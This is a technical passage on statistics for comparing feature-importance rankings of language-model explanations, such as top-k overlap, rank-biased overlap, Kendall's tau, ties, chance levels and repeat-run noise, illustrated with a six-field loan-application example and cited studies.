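Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that two rankings have in common. Jaccard overlap divides the number in common by the number of distinct features in the two top sets together. With $T_k$ and $U_k$ for these sets,

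$$O_k = \frac{|T_k \cap U_k|}{k}, \qquad J_k = \frac{|T_k \cap U_k|}{|T_k \cup U_k|} = \frac{O_k}{2 - O_k}.$$

The formula on the right shows that, for sets of equal size, Jaccard overlap gives the same information as top-$k$ overlap but scores partial overlap lower. At $k = 1$, the overlap with ranking 1 is 0 for ranking 2 and 1 for ranking 3. At $k = 3$, ranking 2 is closer to ranking 1. It has the same top three features in a different order, so its overlap is 1. Ranking 3 has age in its top three instead of employment length, so its overlap is 2/3 and its Jaccard overlap is 1/2. An analyst who picks $k$ after seeing the rankings can therefore make either ranking 2 or ranking 3 look closer to ranking 1.

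One way to avoid relying on a single $k$ is to combine several. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) includes average overlap, the plain mean of the overlaps at every depth down to a limit, among its measures of stability. Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, uses every depth but gives less weight to the deeper ones:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} p^{\,n-1} O_n.$$

The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights shrink. A small $p$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few positions. As Corsi and Urbano (2024) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, researchers widely use rank-biased overlap to compare search engines because it can handle lists that share only some items or stop after a certain depth.

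We use $p = 0.5$ for the loan fields. All the rankings contain the same six fields, so the overlap is 1 at depth 6, and we assume it stays at 1 beyond that.

| Depth | Weight | Overlap, ranking 2 | Overlap, ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 6 and beyond | 0.03125 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying each overlap by its weight and adding the results gives 0.49 for ranking 2 and 0.95 for ranking 3. Nearly all the difference comes from the first row. With $p = 0.9$ the values are 0.89 and 0.96, so an RBO score is hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports $p$. The score also depends on how the software treats the tail. If it stops adding at depth 6, two identical rankings score only 0.47 at $p = 0.9$.

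### The six measures of Krishna and colleagues

Interviews provide some evidence of what people count as disagreement in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who all used attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two of them almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

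The 25 interviewees described four kinds of disagreement. Twenty-one said two explanations disagreed if they had different sets of top features, usually the top five to ten. Eighteen counted a different order among the top features as disagreement, and 19 counted a different direction of effect. One had seen a bankruptcy push a loan towards denial in one explanation and away from it in another. Sixteen looked at the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Almost nobody compared the scores themselves, because 24 thought that scores from different methods were not comparable.

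Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them apply to the top $k$ features:

- Feature agreement is top-k overlap.
- Rank agreement is the share of the top $k$ that appear in both sets and in the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that appear in both sets with the same direction of effect.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same direction.

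The other two measures apply to any set of features the user chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's rho, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Without ties, pairwise rank agreement is tau on another scale, since $\tau = 2 \times \text{agreement} - 1$. Rankings 2 and 3 each put 13 of the 15 pairs in the same order as ranking 1, so their pairwise rank agreement with it is 0.87. At $k = 3$, rank agreement with ranking 1 is 1/3 for ranking 2, which leaves only employment length in place, and 2/3 for ranking 3, which leaves income and debt in place.

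These measures were made for comparing attribution methods, such as LIME and integrated gradients, and Krishna and colleagues did not use them to compare operators. The same formulas work for operators because they require only two lists of scores. The reason for ignoring the scores themselves is that they are hard to compare across methods. A LIME coefficient of 0.3, for example, has no clear relation to a SHAP value of 0.3. This reason is weaker for operators. When an analyst deletes the income line and then replaces the income with an average one, both scores are changes in the same probability of "approve". If that probability falls by 0.30 in one case and 0.05 in the other, the effects differ, even if income ranks first both times. A study of operators can therefore report how far the scores differ as well as how far the ranks do.

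Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, applied four of the six measures to language models that summarize news articles. They added up token scores within each sentence and compared the sentence rankings from DeepLIFT, LIME, Gradient SHAP and attention on 500 articles from each of two datasets. The methods disagreed substantially, and splitting each article into segments before explaining it reduced the disagreement. Part of this reduction could come from the shorter lists alone, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the number of features.

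### How much agreement to expect by chance

If two rankings of $d$ features are unrelated, each of the top $k$ features in one has a $k/d$ chance of being in the top $k$ of the other, so the expected top-k overlap is $k/d$. This is 0.17 for the top three of 18 features and 0.75 for the top three of four. With four features, the overlap cannot fall below 2/3, because each top set leaves out only one feature.

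An observed overlap of 0.80 therefore means very different things in the two cases. A simple correction measures how far the overlap has moved from its chance level towards 1:

$$O_k^{*} = \frac{O_k - k/d}{1 - k/d}.$$

With 18 features, 0.80 becomes 0.76. With four it becomes 0.20.

The table gives the chance level of each measure for six features, next to the results from the example.

| Measure | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 | Average by chance |
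|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Footrule similarity | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Top-3 Jaccard overlap | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Top-3 rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

Chance levels affect how some published figures should be interpreted. For COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants that has seven features ($d = 7$), Krishna and colleagues set $k$ to 5. Unrelated rankings would then have an average feature agreement of 0.71, against 0.50 for pairwise rank agreement and 0.14 for rank agreement. They report that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be somewhat higher than the other measures, but chance levels alone would produce that pattern. Their finding that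 rank agreement falls as $k$ grows is more informative, because its chance level is $1/d$ for every $k$.

For news texts they set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average text length. The agreement expected by chance is therefore about 0.25 for a text of average length but 0.55 for a text of 20 words. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) also sets $k$ to about a quarter of the features in each of its four datasets, which keeps top-k results roughly comparable across the datasets.

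Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained models so that different attribution methods would agree more. On housing data, pairwise rank agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad, a gradient method, rose from 56% to 79%, which is equivalent to a rise in tau from 0.12 to 0.58. The tau values make it clearer that the two methods initially agreed barely more than they would by chance.

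Tau and rho average zero for unrelated rankings, but on short lists they can be high by chance. Two random orders of three features are identical one time in six. With six features, tau reaches 0.73 or more by chance in 20 of the 720 possible orders, or 2.8%. Such a result on a single prompt is fairly good evidence that two rankings are related, but an analyst who checks a hundred prompts should expect about three such results even if the rankings are unrelated.

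### Ties, signs and long tails

With only three trials per field, flip rates such as necessity scores must produce ties among six fields. Suppose contrast substitution gives income 3/3, debt and employment length 2/3 each, and the other three fields 0, while deletion gives the same scores except 1/3 for employment length. Of the 15 pairs, 11 have the same strict order in both rankings, none has opposite orders, and four are tied in at least one ranking. The basic formula for tau gives 11/15 = 0.73 rather than 1 only because of the ties.

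Tau-b corrects for this by shrinking the denominator. With $n_0 = d(d-1)/2$ pairs in total, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ tied pairs in the two rankings,

$$\tau_b = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}}.$$

Here tau-b is 11/√(11 × 12) = 0.96. If the software instead breaks every tie by the order of the fields on the form, the two rankings become identical and tau is 1.00, partly because of the form's layout. Breaking ties at random gives an average tau of 0.73. Tau-b is undefined when no change flips the decision, because every field then ties at zero. A study should report how many prompts it dropped for that reason.

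The usual way to handle ties in rho is to give tied features the average of the positions they occupy, as Schwarzschild and colleagues do, and then compute an ordinary correlation of the ranks, because the short formula above is exact only without ties. The footrule can use the same average positions. Top-k overlap has no standard fix for ties. If only income has a nonzero score under both operators, the other two places in the top three are arbitrary, and filling them in the order the features appear on the form produces a perfect overlap.

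RBO has the same weakness. Corsi and Urbano compared two ways of breaking ties, at random and by document label, and found that the scores differed noticeably in 10% of cases with real search results and 66% with simulated rankings. Breaking ties by label inflated the similarity. They developed separate versions of RBO for ties where the items truly share a position and ties where the items have an order but the data are too coarse to show it. Ties between flip rates from three trials are clearly of the second kind.

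Most studies rank features by the absolute size of their scores, which hides differences in sign. If deleting the age field raises the probability of "approve" by 0.20 and replacing it with an average age lowers the probability by 0.20, age has the same rank under both operators, and tau, rho, RBO and top-k overlap don't reflect the opposite effects. Schwarzschild and colleagues show two explanations with a rho of 1.00 whose signed scores have a correlation of −0.83. But ranking by signed score puts a field with a strong negative effect at the bottom of the list, below fields that have no effect. Ranking by size and reporting sign agreement separately is safer, though sign agreement can't be computed for flip rates, which have no sign.

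A long tail of near-zero scores affects the whole-order measures most. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, of which five matter and the other 195 have scores that differ only by noise. About 95% of the 19,900 token pairs lie entirely within the tail. If two operators rank the five important tokens identically and order the rest at random, the expected tau is 0.05 and the expected rho is 0.07, while RBO with $p = 0.5$ is at least 0.97 and top-5 overlap is 1. If the two rankings instead order the tail identically, perhaps because the software breaks ties by position, but put the top five in opposite orders, tau is 0.999. Top-k overlap is affected by the tail only when $k$ is too large. At $k = 20$, tail tokens fill 15 of the 20 places, and the expected overlap drops to 0.31.

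The number of features ranked may partly explain the image results of Krishna and colleagues. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of each image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored every pixel. The methods also differ, so the number of features cannot explain the whole gap.

All rank measures also ignore how close the scores are. Schwarzschild and colleagues give an example of two methods whose scores correlate almost perfectly but whose ranks look very different. If one operator scores income at 0.31 and debt at 0.30 for the loan prompt, and another operator gives the reverse, the top-1 overlap falls from 1 to 0, even though rerunning the same operator could change the scores by as much.

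### Averaging over prompts

A study with many prompts can average the scores first and compare two overall rankings, or compare the rankings prompt by prompt and average the agreement. The results can be as far apart as possible. In this invented case, the entries are falls in the probability of "approve":

| Applicant | Operator | Income | Existing debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deletion | 0.60 | 0.20 |
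| 1 | Average value | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Deletion | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Average value | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Both operators give income an average importance of 0.40 and debt 0.35, so the overall rankings are identical and tau is 1. For each applicant, however, the operators rank income and debt in opposite orders, and tau is −1. The overall agreement therefore would not justify the explanation a bank sends to any individual customer.

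For claims about a model's overall behaviour, it helps to average scores across prompts before comparing rankings, because noise in the scores for each prompt lowers agreement on single prompts but cancels out in the averages. Krishna and colleagues instead calculated agreement for each data point and then averaged it. Their plot of the full spread for COMPAS showed that 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several data points. Müller and colleagues compared models by the average difference between their explanations, which they describe as a coarse measure because it reflects only consistent differences.

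### Does the choice of measure change conclusions?

In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) tested how easily small edits to a text change its LIME explanation. For each text, a search procedure replaced words with close alternatives, keeping the meaning and the model's prediction the same, until the similarity between the new explanation and the original fell below a threshold of 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%. They repeated the search with nine similarity measures on two datasets, short tweets and descriptions of medical symptoms, with 50 examples for each combination.

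In one example, the edits changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's account of heartburn. The word "heartburn" stayed at the top of the explanation, while "eat" and "choking" swapped positions lower down. The similarity between the two explanations was 0.75 by RBO with $p = 0.5$, 0.72 by Jaccard overlap, 0.50 by the footrule and 0.10 by a measure labelled Kendall's tau.

A larger follow-up, *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025), had the same result. It repeated the comparison with measures that give partial credit when a word in one explanation is a near-synonym of its counterpart in the other. The table shows how often the search succeeded at the 50% threshold.

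| Measure | Tweets | Tweets, synonyms credited | Symptoms | Symptoms, synonyms credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| "Kendall's tau" | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |

LIME explanations of the symptom texts are almost always easy to disrupt under Jaccard overlap, but almost never under RBO with $p = 0.9$. Burger and colleagues conclude that an overly sensitive measure exaggerates an explanation method's weakness, while an overly coarse one hides it. They generally favour RBO as a compromise.

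The central result is convincing, but two details limit what it shows about particular measures. The formula labelled Kendall's tau counts the positions at which the two lists differ, rather than the pairs of features whose order is reversed. If one feature drops from first place to last and the others each move up one, every position differs, so this measure gives a similarity of 0, while the real tau for six features is 0.33. The near-100% success rates therefore do not show that tau itself is too sensitive. The similarity thresholds also require different amounts of change under each measure, even when they are all set at 50%, and this accounts for some of the gap in the table. The result still gives good reason to distrust any statement that explanations are "less than 50% similar" if it does not name the measure.

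The study covers one model type and one attribution method, and Burger and colleagues warn that the results may not transfer to others. The synonym problem in particular should rarely affect a comparison of operators, because every operator's ranking orders the same original features. For example, "income" is listed as "income" in each ranking, whether the analyst deletes the word or replaces it.

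A simulation in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) gives some support for RBO. Across 50,000 random orders of 50 features, RBO changed smoothly as the orders became less alike, while the other measures gave zero similarity for more than half of them. This smoothness makes RBO useful for guiding a search, which needs to detect small improvements, but it is a weaker reason to use RBO to report a result.

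### Matching the measure to the claim

Top-1 overlap is the natural measure for a claim about the top feature, such as "income matters most to this decision". It is the share of prompts on which both operators rank the same feature first, compared with the chance level of $1/d$ for $d$ features. The gap between the two highest scores should be reported with it so that readers can tell a real change in the top feature from a near tie.

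Top-k overlap suits a claim about the top set, such as "the decision depends mainly on income, debt and employment length". The analyst fixes $k$ in advance and reports $k/d$ alongside the overlap. RBO is better when the order near the top matters and no particular $k$ stands out, provided the analyst states $p$ and how the calculation handles ties and the end of the list.

Kendall's tau-b and Spearman's rho are the right measures for a claim about the whole order. Such a claim makes sense mainly for short lists, such as the six loan fields, where every position is meaningful. With more than two perturbation operators, Kendall's W summarizes the overall agreement, and the lowest agreement between any two operators shows whether there is an outlier that W obscures. An analyst could also list only the pairs of fields that every operator ranks in the same order, instead of reporting a single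 number.

No overall measure of agreement is a reliable way to check a claim about a single feature. Suppose an auditor reports that postcode is not among the three most important fields, and a different operator gives a ranking with a top-3 overlap of 0.67. Two of the top three fields are then the same, and the third could be loan purpose, which would leave the auditor's claim intact, or postcode, which would contradict it. The auditor has to check postcode's rank and the direction of its effect under each operator.

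## How much does a ranking change when the operator stays the same?

Agreement between operators should be judged against repeat-run agreement, the agreement between two rankings from the same operator. Suppose an analyst ranks the six loan fields by deleting each one, ranks them again by substituting average values, and finds a Kendall's tau of 0.60 between the two rankings. If the analyst repeats the deletions and the two deletion rankings also have a tau of 0.60, switching operators changed the ranking no more than rerunning deletion did. If each operator instead reproduces its own ranking exactly, the same 0.60 is good evidence that the choice of operator mattered.

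A repeat run shows how much a ranking varies only if it makes new random draws. Rerunning a script with a fixed seed may reproduce the ranking exactly because it draws the same replacement values again.

### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of variation is the sampling of replies. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, and at any temperature above zero the model can approve an application on one run and decline it on the next. Flip rates depend heavily on the reply to the unaltered prompt, which varies too. Suppose the model approves the full application 70% of the time but only 30% of the time without the income line, while deleting the postcode has no effect. If the analyst samples one reply to the full prompt and it is "approve", the expected flip rates are 0.70 for income and 0.30 for postcode. If it is "decline", as it is 30% of the time, the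 rates are 0.30 and 0.70, and postcode ranks above income. Using the most common of several replies as the original decision makes this reversal much less likely.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most likely token, but its output can still vary between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), citing work at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch of requests, but a server may process the same request in a different batch each time. The batch size can change the order of addition, and fixing a random seed does not prevent this. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the rounding differences can change which token the model picks when the top two scores are close.

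*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the noise in token probabilities across several models, processors and batch sizes. The noise was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so scores for borderline applicants are the noisiest. An analyst can estimate the noise by rerunning the same prompts on different setups. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) does this with 12 runtime configurations and records how much the top token's probability varies.

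Other variation comes from the attribution procedure. Random replacement values, such as the borrowed incomes in permutation, change from one draw to the next. Approximate Shapley values depend on which sets of fields the software samples. The wording of the instructions around the fields may also matter. Basu and Chakraborty examined this in the ICE study.

Rankings averaged over inputs also vary with the choice of inputs. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, drew 1,000 samples of 50 records from a bike-sharing dataset and ranked the features of a tree-based model on each sample. One order appeared in 69.4% of samples, and another, with the working-day and month features swapped, appeared in 29.1%.

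### How finely a flip rate can rank features

With three trials per feature, a flip rate has only four possible values, so at least five of the 18 features must share the same rate. Even if the features are spread as evenly as possible over the four values, 32 of the 153 pairs are tied. Giving every feature a different flip rate would take at least 17 trials per feature.

Chance also moves the scores. For a true flip rate $p$ and $n$ independent trials, the standard error is

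$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

so halving it takes four times as many trials. The table shows what this means for two features with true flip rates of 0.4 and 0.6. In the remaining cases the two features tie.

| Trials per feature | Possible scores | Standard error | Correct order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.28 | 54% | 18% |
| 10 | 11 | 0.15 | 76% | 13% |
| 30 | 31 | 0.09 | 93% | 4% |
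| 100 | 101 | 0.05 | 99.7% | 0.2% |

Showing that two features are in the right order takes more trials than getting them in the right order. With $n$ trials per feature, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.48/n}$. A difference of 0.2 needs 47 trials per feature to reach 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Even then, the observed difference will fall short of 0.2 about half the time, so an 80% chance of a significant result takes about 95 trials per feature. That is 570 altered prompts for the six loan fields and 1,710 for 18 features. With three trials per feature, even the largest possible gap, three flips against none, has a two-sided p-value of 0.10 on Fisher's exact test.

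Extra trials help only if their results can differ. At temperature zero with a fixed replacement, 95 trials will mostly return the same reply. If the model outputs the probability of "approve", one query directly gives the value that sampled decisions can only estimate.

### Shapley values when replies are random

Naudot and colleagues used their llmSHAP framework to examine how sampled replies affect Shapley values. They compared leave-one-out scoring with three versions of the Shapley value:

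- Plain Shapley requests a new reply every time a set of features comes up.
- Cached Shapley stores the first reply for each set and reuses it.
- Sliding-window Shapley calculates values within a small group of neighbouring features, with all the others left in the prompt. It then moves along by one feature, repeats the calculation, and averages each feature's values.

They checked each procedure against three properties of the Shapley value. Efficiency is the adding-up property that fresh replies break and caching restores. Symmetry means features with equal contributions get equal scores, and null player means a feature with no contribution scores zero. The numbers of model calls below follow from their analysis of computing requirements, with a window of three features and replies reused within each window.

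| Procedure | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Calls, 6 fields | Calls, 20 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | Yes | Yes | 384 | 21 million |
| Cached | Yes | Yes | Yes | 64 | 1 million |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes | 32 | 144 |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 7 | 21 |

The "yes" entries for symmetry and null player apply only to the observed outputs. For example, the postcode scores zero if adding it never changes the measured output. But when replies are random, some will differ after the postcode is added even if the model ignores it, so its score will rarely be exactly zero. Caching doesn't solve this, because it stores separate random replies for the sets with and without the postcode. It doesn't make the ranking repeatable either, since a second analyst who starts with an empty cache will get different replies.

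Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that caching can make a model look less random than it is in use. They suggest sampling each set several times to stabilize the scores, but this alone does not restore efficiency. Storing the average of ten replies for each set would stabilize the scores and restore efficiency, and would take 640 calls for the loan prompt.

The sliding window fails symmetry because a feature's score depends on its position in the prompt. Naudot and colleagues prove this with a four-feature example in which the first and third features contribute equally but score 1/2 and 1/4. Their calculation omits the features outside the window, although their algorithm includes them. Following the algorithm gives 1 and 3/4, which are still unequal. Reordering the form in a loan prompt could therefore change the ranking even if the order had no effect on the model's output.

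They also tested the procedures on a medical task, in which GPT-4.1 mini named a likely disease from a list of symptoms and each symptom was a feature. As the number of symptoms changed, similarity to plain Shapley varied least for cached Shapley and most for leave-one-out, with the sliding window in between. Plain and cached Shapley estimate the same average values from separate replies, so the similarity between them roughly measures how well repeated runs agree. But it is a cosine similarity between lists of scores, so it does not measure how well the rankings agree.

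### Changing only the output measure

An analyst can also keep the operator and the model's replies the same but measure the change in output differently. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to predict income from 14 fields and heart disease from 13. They deleted whole fields and read the class probabilities directly, without sampling replies, so runs could differ only in the sets of fields sampled. They used at most 800 sets per input, about 5% of the possible non-empty sets for the income task and 10% for the heart task. To score a field, they took the average similarity to the full prompt's output for sets that included the field and subtracted the average for sets that did not.

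They based this similarity on three distances in turn. The L1 distance sums the absolute changes in the class probabilities. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities on a logarithmic scale, and Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric, bounded version of it. These distances can rank the same changes differently. If the probability of "approve" starts at 0.90, a fall to 0.80 is larger than a rise to 0.98 by L1 distance (0.20 against 0.16) but smaller by Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.010 against 0.015).

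Chaudhary and colleagues compared the three rankings by deleting up to ten fields in ranked order and plotting how fast the probability of the original prediction fell. They did not report rank correlations between the three rankings, and the curves cannot replace them, because two rankings that place the same fields near the top in a different order can produce similar curves. The rank correlation they report, about 0.65, compares the language model with XGBoost, a tree-based model, so it reflects a change of model.

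For conventional supervised models, *AICO* (2025) found that replacing squared loss with absolute loss changed the size of the importance scores but not the ranking. Both losses grow with the size of the error, so this is a smaller change than switching between probabilities and decision flips as the measure.

### Importance rankings that models state

Researchers can also ask a model directly which features matter. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) looked for the facts about a person that would best help a model predict that person's answer to a survey question. They gave six Qwen and Llama models a target question and one other question from the same survey, and asked for a score from 0 to 100 for how useful the other question would be as a predictor. Scoring every question in the survey this way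 produced a ranking. They repeated the whole process 100 times for the smaller models and 30 times for the two largest.

The mean Kendall's W across runs was about 0.25 to 0.5, depending on the model. With 100 runs, these values correspond to an average Spearman's rho of 0.24 to 0.49 between two runs. Agreement rose with size among the Llama models, but the largest Qwen model had the lowest mean in its family. For some target questions, the larger models reproduced their order almost perfectly. Each prompt contained only one candidate question, so list order cannot explain the variation. Ties may have affected the results, because the surveys had 207 to 582 variables and only 101 scores were available.

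Fröhling and colleagues took these rankings from the models' statements about importance, not from removing an attribute and measuring the change in the prediction. The W values therefore do not directly measure how repeatable deletion or any other operator is. They do matter for studies that compare a model's stated ranking with a measured one. If the stated ranking changes this much between runs, a single mismatch may reflect noise in the statement.

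### Testing whether one feature ranks above another

Neuhof and Benjamini turn uncertainty in the scores into a range of possible ranks for each feature. They compare every pair of features with a paired t-test. If $\bar{d}$ is the average difference between two features' scores over $n$ inputs and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of those differences, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}.$$

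Pairing removes noise that affects both features equally, such as when every score is high on a particular input. The same test can compare features on a single prompt by using repeated trials instead of inputs, if there are enough trials for the averages to be roughly normal.

Six fields make 15 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions makes 30 tests, so some will look significant by chance. Holm's procedure corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/30, or 0.0017, the next below 0.05/29, and so on until one fails. A field's best possible rank is one plus the number of fields reliably above it, and its worst is six minus the number reliably below it.

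Suppose income scores reliably above every field except debt, debt scores reliably above age, postcode and loan purpose, and employment length scores reliably above age and postcode. Then income ranks 1 or 2, debt ranks 1 to 3, and employment length ranks 2 to 4. The analyst can say that the top field is income or debt, but not which. The ranges are all correct simultaneously with 95% confidence, so they remain valid if the analyst reports only the top-ranked fields.

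This caution makes the ranges wide. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use a more powerful test that compares the top feature with all the others and allows for the fact that it was chosen because it scored highest. If the top feature passes, the second faces those below it, and so on until one fails. When the runner-up is the closest rival, the first test at the 5% level reduces to

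$$\frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}} > 1.96,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two highest scores. Solving this for the number of trials gives the figure of 47 above. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest a margin of about 10% on top. They assume that the scores are independent, which fails if every flip rate depends on the same reply to the original prompt. The paired test suits that case better.

Goldwasser and Hooker applied their test to Shapley estimates for neural networks trained on tabular data. For more than a quarter of the inputs in German Credit, a loan dataset, they could not verify even the top feature at the 5% level. At the other extreme, they verified the top six for one input. The networks always gave the same output for a given input, so all the uncertainty came from the sampling in the Shapley estimates. A language model that samples its replies would add more uncertainty.

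An analyst who keeps adding trials until a result becomes significant will get too many false positives, because each extra look at the data is another chance for one. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two remedies. One is a sequential test that stays valid no matter when the analyst stops. The other discards the samples for any pair of features that fails the significance test and draws a larger new set. The second method does most of its sampling for pairs near the top of the ranking whose importance scores are close. In one income-prediction example, the leading feature needed only the initial 100 samples because its score was far above the next feature's.

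### Correcting agreement between operators for noise

If the gap between income and debt is significant under deletion, more deletion runs would probably give the same order, but replacing features with their average values might not. To compare operators, the analyst should run each one several times on the same prompts and calculate how closely the rankings agree within and between operators.

For correlations, a correction devised by the psychologist Charles Spearman estimates what the agreement would be without noise. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between operators, and $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ are their repeat-run correlations,

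$$r_{AB}^{*} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}}.$$

Suppose the rankings from deletion and average-value replacement have a correlation of 0.60, while two deletion runs have a correlation of 0.80 and two average-value runs 0.70. Correcting for noise gives 0.60/√(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.80, so noise accounts for about half of the gap between 0.60 and perfect agreement. Both repeat-run correlations are necessary because some operators are noisier than others. Permutation, for example, adds random replacement values that deletion does not have.

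The formula assumes that the noise in different runs is independent. It is exact for correlations between scores but only approximate for rho. It can give values above 1 when the repeat-run correlations are low or come from few prompts. It does not apply to top-k overlap. If two deletion runs share 70% of their top three fields, and a deletion run shares 65% with a run that substitutes average values, it is simplest to report both numbers.

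A permutation test can show whether such a gap is larger than chance would produce. The analyst subtracts the average agreement between operators from the average agreement within them, then shuffles the operator labels among the runs and recalculates the gap many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the gap is at least as large as the real one. Three runs of each operator on a single prompt are too few, because six runs split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value cannot go below 0.10. With four runs of each, there are 35 splits and the lowest possible p-value is 0.03. With many prompts, the analyst can shuffle the labels within each prompt and average the gaps, so fewer runs per prompt are enough.

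## How much do results change when the operator changes?

Studies that change the operator measure different things, and few measure feature rankings. The direct test is to rank the same features with two operators and compare the rankings.

A study can instead keep one ranking fixed and test whether it is faithful, meaning whether it reflects what the model does. Suppose an explanation of a loan approval ranks income and existing debt as the two most important of six fields. The analyst keeps those two, removes the other four and checks whether the model still approves the loan. The verdict can depend on the operator used to remove the fields, so the same ranking may pass when the analyst deletes them and fail when the analyst overwrites them with unrelated text. Basu and Chakraborty measured verdicts of this kind.

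Researchers also compare attribution methods, such as attention and integrated gradients, by scoring their explanations on a faithfulness test. A different operator might change which method scores best. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this happens. The result helps with choosing a method, but it does not show whether two operators would rank income and debt differently.

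### Direct comparisons of feature order

A brief search of papers from mid-2024 onwards found none that correlates feature rankings from different operators on the same prompts. The search did not cover older papers or work on tracing answers to retrieved documents, so such studies may exist.

Some researchers have made similar comparisons for parts of the model instead of parts of the prompt. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the connections between components of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to classify sentiment. The ranking depends on a corrupted version of the text that contains a filler token. The rankings produced with "neutral", "blank" or "abc" as the filler correlated strongly with the ranking produced with a mask token. However, all four fillers are similar replacements, and a correlation over every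 connection mostly reflects the many connections that have little effect.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the attention heads of a small GPT-2 model to find backup heads, which take over when other heads are disabled. It compares four operators, which replace a head's output with zeros, the average output, an output from another prompt or position, or random noise. Each ranking is scored by AUC, the chance that it places a true backup above another head, where guessing gives 0.5. Disabling one head at a time gave AUCs from 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the operator. Scoring each head after disabling others gave 0.94 to 0.97 across all four. The scoring rule therefore mattered more than the operator in this experiment, although two rankings with the same AUC can still order the heads differently.

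*Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) offers suggestive evidence that the operator matters for prompts. It examines machine-generated prompts, which are strings of tokens that an algorithm finds to make a model produce a chosen text. The researchers pruned these prompts, then replaced the remaining tokens one by one. Some tokens, which they call fillers, could be swapped for many unrelated tokens without changing the output, while key tokens had few substitutes. If the pruning removed every unnecessary token, then deleting a filler changes the output but replacing it usually does not. Fillers would then score high under deletion and near zero under random replacement. These strings are very different from ordinary prompts, so the result shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are.

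Rauba and colleagues published a table of rank correlations for the words of a prompt, but they varied the model, not the operator. Spearman's rho between the word rankings of seven models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, averaging 0.15 over the 21 pairs. A similar table comparing operators, with correlations between repeat runs of the same operator on the diagonal, would show directly how much the rankings depend on the operator.

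### Average necessity under three operators

Pawar and colleagues come closest to comparing rankings of prompt features across operators, because they scored the same features with more than one operator. In their adviser task, a model reads a client profile with 18 fields, picks one of 13 financial advisers and names the three fields that most influenced its choice. In the risk task, it rates a prompt from 1 to 5 and names the three most influential kinds of risk. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, drawn from eight categories such as profanity and jailbreak attempts. Each task had 100 synthetic cases, run at temperature zero.

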